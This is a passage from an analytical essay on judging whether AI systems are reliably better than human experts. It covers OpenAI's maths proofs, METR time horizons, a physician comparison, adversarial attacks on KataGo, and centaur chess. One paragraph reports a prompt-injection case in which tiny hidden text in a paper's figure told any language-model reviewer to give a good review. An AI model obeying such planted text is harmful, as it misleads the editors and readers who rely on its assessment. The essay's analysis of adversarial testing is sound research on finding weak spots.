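Sutherland comes closer to a specific prediction, since he expects the problems to be in the proofs without Lean versions. But this is still like predicting that a chess engine will lose a few games out of a thousand. To show that the model is inefficient relative to him, he would have to say which kinds of argument it gets wrong and correctly predict those errors in new manuscripts. Mathematicians may learn to do this as they read more of the model's manuscripts.

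### When the checked proof is a different proof

Lean checks the code, not the paper that people read, so it doesn't settle every dispute about correctness. For example, on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its most famous result, that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found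 two different proofs.

The mismatch therefore gives little reason to doubt that the problem is solved, but it means a reader can't use the Lean certificate to rule out a mistake on a given page of the paper.

Even if the proof is correct, there is some doubt about how far the model surpassed the experts. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected this prize problem to be the next one solved. Two of the mathematicians working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, have accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

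OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released its work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can check the proof, it isn't evidence of either superhuman ability or error.

### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

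METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliably models complete longer tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, then calculates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a given level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completes about half the tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% time horizon is about 3 hours, so it still fails at about one in five tasks of that length.

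METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β says how steeply the odds fall. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so horizons of 16 and 3 hours give a β of about 0.83. By this formula, Mythos Preview should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks, and its success rate should reach 99% only for tasks that take a person about four minutes. If its true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% figure is even shorter.

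The four-minute figure is unreliable because the formula may not hold for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. For longer tasks, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. The 16-hour figure is also uncertain, because METR considers its tasks too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

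A gap between the two horizons also doesn't prove that a model has weak spots. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts at ten tasks. It might always complete five of them and always fail the other five, or it might have an even chance on each attempt at every task. A horizon alone can't distinguish these cases. In the first, an expert could learn which tasks not to give the model, but in the second, the expert could predict only the failure rate, not which attempts would fail.

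The horizons also do not show that Mythos Preview exceeds experts, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long people took to finish it and do not include how often people succeeded. A person who can finish a 16-hour task nine times out of ten is more reliable than the model at that task, though probably much slower.

In results METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models on work that matters for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly but remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When the researchers asked models to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse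 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are easier to predict than those on software tasks because they belong to a recognisable class. They are still an example of jagged ability, since the models were below human level at the tasks they failed.

Results from everyday work may be less impressive than METR's software results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. This could be because real work is messier than automatically scored tests. But people may also give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

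### A blinded comparison with doctors

Medicine allows a more direct comparison with experts. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, which they extended in 2025. They gave o1 and two experienced hospital physicians the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model.

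Using only the information available when the patients arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases. The two physicians did so in 55% and 50%. The model was better on average, but 76 patients are too few to measure its lead precisely. The physicians worked from written records, without seeing or questioning the patients.

Of 76 patients, o1 diagnosed 51 correctly and the better physician diagnosed 42 correctly. With these totals, the physician could have been right about all 25 of the patients whom o1 misdiagnosed, or about none of them. In the first case, o1 would have a blind spot that an ordinary physician could correct, while in the second, the physician could not have corrected any of o1's errors.

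Even the first situation would not show that physicians could predict o1's errors. To find out, specialists would have to examine each of its misses, look for a pattern, and test whether it holds for new patients.

### Where the analogy with games breaks down

Research, unlike a game, has no fixed rules that decide what counts as doing well. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician told a colleague he found one of OpenAI's manuscripts unintelligible and would have thrown it away as a journal editor. If a proof only has to be correct, his complaint resembles that of a Go spectator who sees a slack move and thinks the program has blundered. But many mathematicians also want a proof to explain why something is true, and an unreadable proof is worse by that standard.

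Open tasks also lack an oracle, like the endgame tables in chess, that can show which answer is right. When OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean can replace much of that review for a proof, but it can't check whether a diagnosis was reasonable or a research plan worth pursuing. Experts who might be weaker than the model have to judge those, and if they disagree with it, they have no oracle to settle the question.

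Third, a language model usually has no single opponent. KataGo's weak spot mattered because the adversary could steer every game towards a ring. A mathematical problem doesn't change to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a model may go a long time without meeting the kind of argument it handles worst. Exploitability has no exact meaning here either, because there is no fair game value to measure a loss against.

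Some people do act as opponents, however. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper in which someone hid an instruction for any language model reviewing it to give a good assessment. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Whoever hid it was counting on a predictable error, in which a model obeys text it should only evaluate. A human reviewer who noticed the instruction could easily ignore it.

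Finding such errors takes repeated access to the model. Anyone can download KataGo, but mathematicians cannot use the model that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts. The company says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce its results. For now, outsiders can find errors in the proofs OpenAI chose to publish, but they cannot test whether the model would repeat them.

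## Why the weak spots survive: the cases compared

Outsiders cannot yet check whether the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts would repeat its mistakes. Researchers could reproduce the mistakes of many of the game programs, and sometimes they changed a program or its training to see whether the mistake went away.

| Case | Evidence of strength | Error | Proof | Could an unaided expert see it? | Did more search or retraining remove it? |
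|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, game 4 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Wrong reply to move 78 | Lee won, and KataGo later found that AlphaGo could have kept its lead | Yes, players soon named a better reply | A version with more training answered correctly |
| KataGo | Hundreds of Elo points above the top human, by estimate | Lets a ring of stones die | Opponents captured such rings repeatedly | Yes, even an amateur could | Only in part, since new attacks still worked |
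| Leela, Plaskett's puzzle | Probably stronger than any human | Missed a forced mate | Stockfish found the mate | Tal did, but other grandmasters failed | Not with 60 million positions |
| AlphaZero, fortresses | Briefly trained version of a superhuman program | Overrates the side with more material | Puzzles with known solutions | Usually | Practice helped, but less with unfamiliar fortresses |
| Nim program | Beat only earlier versions of itself | Misses winning moves | An exact rule | Yes, with the rule | More search helped in some positions |
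| Chomp program | Self-play only | Gives up a win on move 1 | A solver | Not tested | Training on the solver's answers removed most errors |
| Slumbot (poker) | Second in a 2016 computer competition | Treats different hands as identical | A tester won heavily from it | Not tested | Not tested |
| One-against-one Dota 2 bot | Unbeaten by professionals for a week | Loses its tower when players lure its creeps | Players repeated the trick | Yes | Unknown |
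| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | Hundreds of claimed new results | A wrong sign in a proof | A check of the argument | Yes, by checking the proof | Outsiders cannot test it |
| Go programs far ahead | From amateur level to superhuman | Give away points | None, if the win is safe | Experts see only the lost points | Nothing to remove |

Nobody has shown that the Nim, Chomp or poker programs in the table could beat strong human players. They are still useful because their games are simple enough, or their designs open enough, that researchers can look for the cause of an error.

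There are four main explanations for these errors. Self-play may rarely reach the positions where a program goes wrong, or the network may fail to capture a feature that decides those positions. The search may follow moves the network wrongly rates highly. An apparent error may also be a sensible move for a program with a different goal. Several of these explanations can apply to the same case.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

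A self-play program learns from the positions that copies of itself reach. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a program that finds one learns to defend against it. But their attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves to set up and looks hopeless for most of that time, so a copy of KataGo is unlikely to try it.

The best evidence that these mistakes come from a lack of similar positions in training is AlphaZero's experience with fortresses. When Zahavy and colleagues started self-play games from the puzzle positions, AlphaZero learned to solve nearly all of them. More training also corrected AlphaGo's reply to move 78, but that training changed too many things at once to show that the same lack had caused the mistake.

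KataGo is harder to explain. Starting some of its training games from ring positions stopped the original adversary but not newly trained ones. A lack of practice can explain why KataGo misjudged rings at first, but not why it learned so little from later practice.

A more general remedy is to start self-play games from many different positions, rather than from positions chosen to fix a known fault. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) tested this with a program called Go-Exploit. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and varies its moves mainly in the first few turns, so it gets less variety later in the game. Go-Exploit starts some of its games from an archive of other positions. The archive holds positions from earlier games and, in one version, also positions that the program only looked at during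 its search.

After the same number of training steps, the versions of Go-Exploit scored 59% to 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go on a small 9 by 9 board. Their value networks also predicted results better. In 9 by 9 Go, their average squared error was 0.214 to 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero.

Besides variety, the number of finished games may also explain part of the improvement. Games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step and its value network had more results to learn from.

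Trudeau and Bowling also didn't train an adversary against Go-Exploit, and they measured its errors in games that began from the normal opening position. The experiment shows that varied starts make learning faster, but not that they remove weak spots. The archive can hold many copies of a common position, so Go-Exploit still practises common positions more than rare ones. KataGo already branched some of its training games by playing a different move from the original, and it still had trouble with rings.

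In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself may cause the weakness. A program that faces only an opponent of the same strength that chooses moves the same way may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that works in normal games but fails on rings. They suspect self-play mainly because the vision transformer shared the weakness, but they allow that the cause may be deep learning more generally. The idea remains a conjecture, which someone could test by training an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents and then attacking it.

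### Features that the network fails to capture

Some errors persist because the network has not learned a feature that decides the position, such as a closed ring in Go or parity in Nim. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs fail to represent rings even after training on many games in which a ring decided the result. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the program learned to stop particular rings but not rings in general, which supports their argument.

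Wang and colleagues found that a few channels deep in KataGo's network respond very differently to positions with intact rings and positions with broken ones. This links those channels to the error but does not explain how the error arises, and nobody has reported correcting it by altering the channels.

In Nim, the program found more winning moves when tables replaced the networks, so poor generalisation by the policy network was probably part of the problem.

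To test whether their Chomp program lacked information, Kong and colleagues showed it the three most recent positions instead of one. Earlier work had proposed this remedy for Nim, where comparing two positions reveals which heap changed and by how much. It didn't help in Chomp, where the program's rate of matching the solver fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9 by 10 board and from 47.4% to 46.3% on the 10 by 11. The researchers point out that one bite in Chomp can remove a whole block of squares, so recent positions reveal less about the winning rule.

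Training on the solver's answers worked much better, which suggests that self-play gives a weak training signal. But Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated this cause. They would still need to vary the amount of search and the network's design, and compare their method with ones like Go-Exploit.

Wins from lost positions may weaken that signal, but they did not stop the program from learning good moves once it had better labels. When it trained on the solver's answers, it played far better on the 9 by 10 board, even though the share of lost positions that ended in a win rose from 3.1% to 14.0%. On the 10 by 11 board, that share fell from 4.3% to zero.

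In the poker programs, people caused most of the problem when they chose to treat similar hands as identical.

Rare positions and missing features probably reinforce each other. If rings decide very few training games, a network can predict nearly all results without learning how a ring differs from an ordinary group.

### Search that follows the network's mistakes

Search is supposed to correct the network's mistakes, but the network also guides which moves get searched. Plaskett's puzzle is the clearest test of this explanation. Maharaj and colleagues left Leela unchanged but played the correct first move for it, and it then found the mate. Before that, it had spent most of its search on a different move.

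The researchers suggest training Leela on forced checkmates, or having it generate likely mating positions and search for a way to reach them, but they tested neither idea.

KataGo's rings are a different problem because the network's estimates are wrong for almost every position until shortly before the capture. Searching a few moves ahead therefore mostly produces more wrong estimates. More search helps once it reaches the capture, but in some positions even a billion visits were not enough.

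A mistaken preference can therefore explain why search fails to correct an error, but not why the network had that preference.

### Moves that serve a different goal

Slack moves look like errors only if moves are judged by points. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* found that the Go programs' apparent excess of errors disappeared in contested positions alone. This is strong evidence, but nobody intervened by making the same programs play for points to see whether the slack moves disappeared.

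This explanation doesn't apply to KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups or to AlphaGo's move 79, because both programs were playing to win and these errors made them lose. The passing trick against KataGo is a less clear case, since passing was an error only under the computer scoring rules.

Nobody has shown which explanation applies to the language models. The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscript could come from an unusual kind of argument, a missing concept or a random slip, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

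### How an average hides a flaw

Suppose two players are equal except that one has a flaw that comes up in one game in 200 and always loses that game. The flawed player wins half of the other 199, so its score is

199/200 × 50% = 49.75%

Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference for a score of S:

D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

With S = 0.4975, D is −1.7, so the flaw costs about 2 Elo points.

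Now suppose an opponent wins 97 games out of 100 by forcing the flaw and loses the other three. The flawed player scores 3%, a rating deficit of about 600 points. The flaw is the same as before, and the deficit arises because this opponent knows how to reach it.

A rare flaw lowers a player's rating, measured against an otherwise equal player, by roughly 347 rating points times the share of games in which the flaw appears. A flaw that loses one game in 1,000 lowers the rating by about a third of a point. Developers who judge a new version by its match results could easily accept a change that adds ten points in ordinary positions and introduces a flaw that subtracts two.

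A match between two copies of the same program would reveal even less. Both copies have the flaw, so each would score 50% on average no matter how often the flaw appeared.

### Cycles among players

Elo ratings can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Go has such a cycle, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary's rating would be the highest of the three if it were based on games against KataGo, and the lowest if it were based on games against amateurs.

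Results are transitive if they contain no such cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy become more transitive as skill increases. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the amount of cycling. The top is widest in the middle, where players of similar strength have different styles that counter one another. It narrows towards the strongest strategies, and also towards the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything.

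The proof that huge cycles exist uses hypothetical strategies that each encode an identifying number in their early moves. Each strategy decodes its opponent's number and looks up in a shared table which of the two should win. Both then play to produce that result. If each player can send n bits of information before either result becomes impossible, the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, including one enormous cycle.

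In Go, each player could use half the board to send about 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No one would play this way to win, and the proof doesn't show that cycles become rare among strong players.

Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments with real games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far standard search programs searched and which random choices they made. Some of the programs tried to lose. They then looked for a mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside as a group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means that many players counter one another. The largest groups were of middling skill.

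*JiangJun* (2023), a paper about a Chinese chess program, found the same shape in that game, with smaller groups at high and low Elo ratings. The history of computer chess also fits. According to Zahavy and colleagues, players developed tactics to exploit engines' blind spots, but these worked less often as engines improved. They mention grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's results against modern engines as an exception.

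Wang and colleagues present KataGo's defeats as a challenge to this view, because their adversary beats a program far stronger than any professional but loses to most amateurs. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so all three would have to be in the same layer.

Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that real games are less orderly. Their looser version requires only that a stronger group, using its best mixture of players, does at least as well as a weaker one. A weak player can still beat a particular strong one.

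Their evidence about strong Go players is also limited. The Go experiment they discuss used a 3 by 3 board, and they did not train any of its players to find another player's faults. A sample of ordinary players can contain few cycles because none of them plays like KataGo's adversary.

The claim must hold for perfect play, because a perfect player can't lose a match in which both sides take each colour equally often, and so can't be part of a cycle. But KataGo, a Go program, is hundreds of Elo points above the best human and still far enough from perfect play to be part of one.

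Chess may be different from Go, but the evidence is weak. The adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained failed against the later versions of their chess program, but that program was far from superhuman. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest trying their attack on strong programs for other games.

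## How to judge whether a system is reliably better than experts

People who call a system "better than experts" may mean that it gets better results on average, does better in nearly every case, is hard to exploit, or cannot be improved by expert advice. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, only the first was true of the KataGo network that researchers attacked in 2022.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | KataGo in 2022 |
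|---|---|---|
| Better on average | A match, or a blind comparison on the same cases | Yes, by hundreds of Elo points on the researchers' estimate |
| Better on nearly every case | Results for each case, including rare kinds of case | No, because it misjudged rings |
| Hard to exploit | Well-equipped opponents who train against it and fail | No, because an adversary won 97% of its games |
| Not improvable by expert advice | Teams of an expert and the system that do no better than the system alone | No, because an amateur could have told it when to save its ring |

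One of these claims can also be true without another. Nobody can exploit a player who picks at random in rock, paper, scissors, but that player only breaks even against a beginner. In the Boston emergency department study, o1 beat both physicians on average, but the totals don't show whether it was better on nearly every case.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is

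(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. For low failure rates this limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure would lower it to about 0.1%. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit would be about 1.6%.

Confirming a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 endgame positions when it used search. To show that another engine errs less often than that, a tester would need about 87,000 trials without a mistake.

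What counts as a trial also matters. A program with a 1% chance of a serious error on each move has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 moves, if the errors are independent. Also, 300 games that all follow the same opening are not 300 independent trials.

The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. If KataGo had won 300 games in a row against professionals, a tester would have been right to put its failure rate in such games at 1% or less. The adversary would still have beaten it 97 times in 100, because those games come from a different source. A tester who knew about rings could have sampled 300 ring positions separately, but before 2022 hardly anyone had a reason to.

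### When to believe an expert's objection

An expert watching a strong program will sometimes object to a move. Whether to believe the objection depends on how often the program errs in that kind of position and how good the expert is.

Suppose the expert objects to 60% of the program's real errors and to 5% of its sound moves. Real errors make up 1% of the program's moves in ordinary positions and half of its moves in a known weak spot. The table shows the results for 10,000 moves in each kind of position (all the figures are invented).

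| | Ordinary positions | Known weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 5,000 |
| Objections to real errors | 60 | 3,000 |
| Objections to sound moves | 495 | 250 |
| Share of objections that are right | 11% | 92% |

The expert judges moves equally well in both columns. In ordinary positions, most of the expert's objections are wrong because so many of the moves are sound.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

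odds that the objection is right = odds that the move is an error × 60% / 5%

So an expert's objection to a move multiplies the odds that the move is an error by 12. The objection is more likely right than wrong if the program errs on more than one move in 13.

Experts can make their objections more convincing by objecting less often. Suppose an expert objects only when they can show a continuation that punishes the move, and therefore objects to just 30% of real errors and 0.1% of sound moves. An objection then multiplies the odds that the move is an error by 300, and it is right about 75% of the time even in ordinary positions.

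An objection with an 11% chance of being right is a poor reason to overrule the program, but it raises the estimated probability of an error elevenfold. That may justify a longer search or a check by a program with a different design.

It is hard to know whether a system is reliably better than experts in a particular kind of position. Before the ring attack, KataGo's users would have trusted it in ring positions and dismissed a correct objection. If someone repeatedly objects to the system's play in the same kind of position and can say what will go wrong, that is a reason to test that kind of position separately.

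### Teams of humans and chess engines

If a chess engine is efficient relative to a player, the player can't improve on its moves. A direct test is to let the player overrule the engine and see whether the team scores better than the same engine alone, with the same hardware and time.

Showing that an engine helps a player isn't enough to show that it is better than the player. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) draws this distinction and cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues across many kinds of task. On average, people did better with an AI's help than without it, but the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

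Chess players have been running a rough version of the test since the 2000s. In "freestyle" tournaments, players may consult any engine, and engines may also enter alone. In June 2005, two amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters to win the first big event (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Two entries from Hydra, a chess computer that ran on special hardware, went out before the quarter-finals.

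The amateurs were rated only 1685 and 1398, so they probably did not win by knowing more chess than the engines. Garry Kasparov explained such results by arguing that skill at running several engines together could make up for weaker chess. If so, their win shows that a well-managed group of engines can beat a badly managed one, not that an expert can see an engine's mistakes.

Engines on their own soon did well too. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control came first of 112 entrants in a qualifying tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished only sixth in the final, which was won by Vasik and Iweta Rajlich, a married couple who played as a team.

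*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a later engine, to compare the quality of play in 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but their average error was slightly higher than the engines'. Average error is the better measure, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good.

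A 2014 tournament gives a more direct comparison. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played 96 games against engines alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, a score of about 56%. The teams had played White more often, and weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to about 54%.

Even that small lead could be luck. If the two sides had been equally strong, the teams would still have won at least 24 of the 37 decisive games about one time in 20. The teams won four games, lost four and drew 22 against one private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from better hardware or from using several engines, not from human judgement.

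One game shows how a human can add nothing to his engines' analysis. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, settled for an equal ending when he could have won with a queen check, because he trusted his engines, which had rated the check as a draw. In a later test, Stockfish found the winning move after three minutes, but another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes just to begin to favour it.

By 2017, teams and engines performed nearly equally well. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, who played in that year's event, estimated every entrant's performance after 20 rounds. Among entrants with at least 19 games in one mode, the top five were two engines and three teams, all rated within 13 points of one another. These estimates are rough because he had adjusted some results by hand and found mistakes in the records of who had used an engine alone. About 89% of the games he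 had analysed earlier in the event were draws.

The tournaments fit Yudkowsky's date of about 2016 for efficient chess fairly well, but they show the teams' lead shrinking to almost nothing rather than the teams falling clearly behind.

A weaker partner could still be useful if somebody knew when to use its moves. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Leela with Maia, a network that imitates human players, and found a high potential for the pair to do better than either alone. A third network learned to recognise which partner had the advantage better than a chess expert did.

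### Correspondence chess

In international correspondence chess, players have almost unlimited time for each move and may use engines. If human advice still added much, the players with the best advice should keep beating the others.

Draws have become much more common in the world championship finals of correspondence chess. CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation, lists the results of the first 32 finals. Draws made up 26% of the games in the first final, which began in 1950, 54% in the final that began in 1999, and 93% in the one that began in 2017.

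In the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, so only four of the remaining 123 games were decisive. Jon Edwards won the title with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

Ten players shared the next title. Uski (2023) noted in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. Nine wins were then recorded after one player, Aleksandr Dronov, died. Nickel (2025) wrote in *Not all draws are the same* that by November 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. Organisers were by then testing a system that awards extra points for some draws.

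Edwards describes how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one opening, the engines of the time recommended castling for White because it led to an ending with an extra pawn, but Black could draw that ending by blockading the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different ending, which he won. The engines had overrated the side with more material, as they do with fortresses, and a human who understood blockades could predict this mistake. Edwards thinks newer engines have left players very few such chances.

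The draws are good evidence that differences in human skill now matter little in these games. They are weaker evidence about engines in general, because both sides use an engine and neither faces one playing without human help. The games also start from normal openings, where play may already be so close to perfect that no advice could change the result. An engine that misjudged some unusual type of position could still draw all of these games.

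A team's advantage also depends on its opponent. An amateur who told KataGo when to defend its rings would hardly change its results in ordinary games, but could prevent nearly all of its losses to the original adversary. A fair test of expert advice should therefore include opponents who look for weak spots.

### Measuring human experts in the same way

We also need to know how often the experts make mistakes and in which cases. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) took chess positions with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games played online and a million tournament games between top players. They used endgame tables to find the real errors, which they call blunders.

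They measured how dangerous a position is by the share of its legal moves that are blunders, β. A simple formula roughly fits how often people go wrong:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how strongly players favour a safe move over a blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. The formula gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
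|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this formula, top players in very dangerous positions blunder more often than amateurs in moderately dangerous ones. In the games themselves, players rated 2700 erred more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

An average error rate can mislead us unless the system and the experts face the same positions. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on every relevant position in the endings they studied, including many that would never come up in a game, while Anderson and colleagues used positions that people had reached. The ratio of the two error rates is therefore a poor measure of how much better Leela is. The time limits should also match, and many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

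In a few common positions, higher-rated amateurs blundered more often than lower-rated ones, even though they had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. So if we reject a system because an expert does better in some kind of position, we are holding it to a standard that experts don't always meet against weaker players. A fairer comparison would count both the errors that only the system makes and those that only experts make.

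Human errors are predictable too. Anderson and colleagues showed about 720 people pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which position White then blundered. The participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An algorithm given the number of blunders among the available moves was right 79% of the time.

Researchers could give grandmasters the same quiz about an engine's errors. A score above 50% would not show that the engine is inefficient, because the grandmasters might just be picking the harder position. They should also have to name the engine's likely mistake and a better move. If they could do that reliably, in positions they had never analysed with a computer, they would have found the kind of weakness that Arbital's definition of efficiency rules out.

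### Does it matter whether a system is efficient?

Commenters on Arbital's entry disagreed about how much efficiency matters. The entry argues that corporations are not superintelligences because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when the company fires a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake.

One commenter objected that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs a system to be efficient, although efficiency would be enough to produce many important effects. A system that is smarter than people in some ways can already be valuable or dangerous. In the commenter's view, becoming smarter in every way doesn't change the kind of economic value or safety problem involved, and mainly affects how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

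One respondent defended the idea of efficiency as a check on bad predictions. People sometimes predict that a very capable AI will pursue a goal in a particular way, even though a human can think of a better one. If the AI is efficient, we can reject that prediction, because the AI would have found the better way too. The respondent also called efficiency a plausible result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that people often assume it when their argument needs much less.

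The objector is right that a system can matter a great deal without being efficient. KataGo changed how people study Go while it still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. It also shows that a program can play Go at a superhuman level without being efficient at it. The fortress puzzles give some reason to doubt the reply's suggestion that a program must be efficient at chess to play it at a superhuman level.

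We can still use efficiency to check predictions about a system, provided we have evidence that the system is efficient in the relevant cases. A high average score isn't enough to show this. Someone who predicted in 2021 that KataGo would let a huge ring of stones die would have sounded foolish but been right.

Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The commenter assumed that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and that, by definition, it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. So if a human could predict one of its errors, it could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. KataGo is far better than humans at Go but worse than an amateur at predicting its own mistakes with rings of stones, so a system can be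 very good at a task without being equally good at finding its own errors in it.

### A practical order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, since there is little point in training an adversary against a system that fails on ordinary cases.

1. **Random cases.** Draw them from the work the system will actually do, and give experts the same cases under the same conditions. This measures the average difference and puts a limit on the failure rate for that kind of work.

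2. **Rare cases.** Ask experts and developers where they would expect trouble, then test each kind of case separately. A random sample of 300 games might not contain a single fortress. If a class of cases produces many errors, later objections from experts in that class deserve more trust.

3. **Consistency checks.** These need no answer key, so they also work on cases that no expert can judge. Testers should search for contradictions as well as sample at random, as the researchers did with Leela. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the answers are right.

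4. **Trained adversaries.** Freeze the system and train an opponent to beat it or, if the task has no opponent, a program that looks for inputs on which it fails. Report how much computing power this took and how much search the system used, because a failed attack means little without a serious effort behind it. If the attack works, ask a person to repeat it without a computer, which would show that the system is not efficient relative to them.

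5. **Fresh adversaries after each repair.** Running the old attack again shows only whether that attack still works, and KataGo's repaired networks resisted old attacks but lost to new ones. Testers should train each new adversary until its win rate stops rising, and then repeat the random cases to check that the repair has not made the system worse at its ordinary work.
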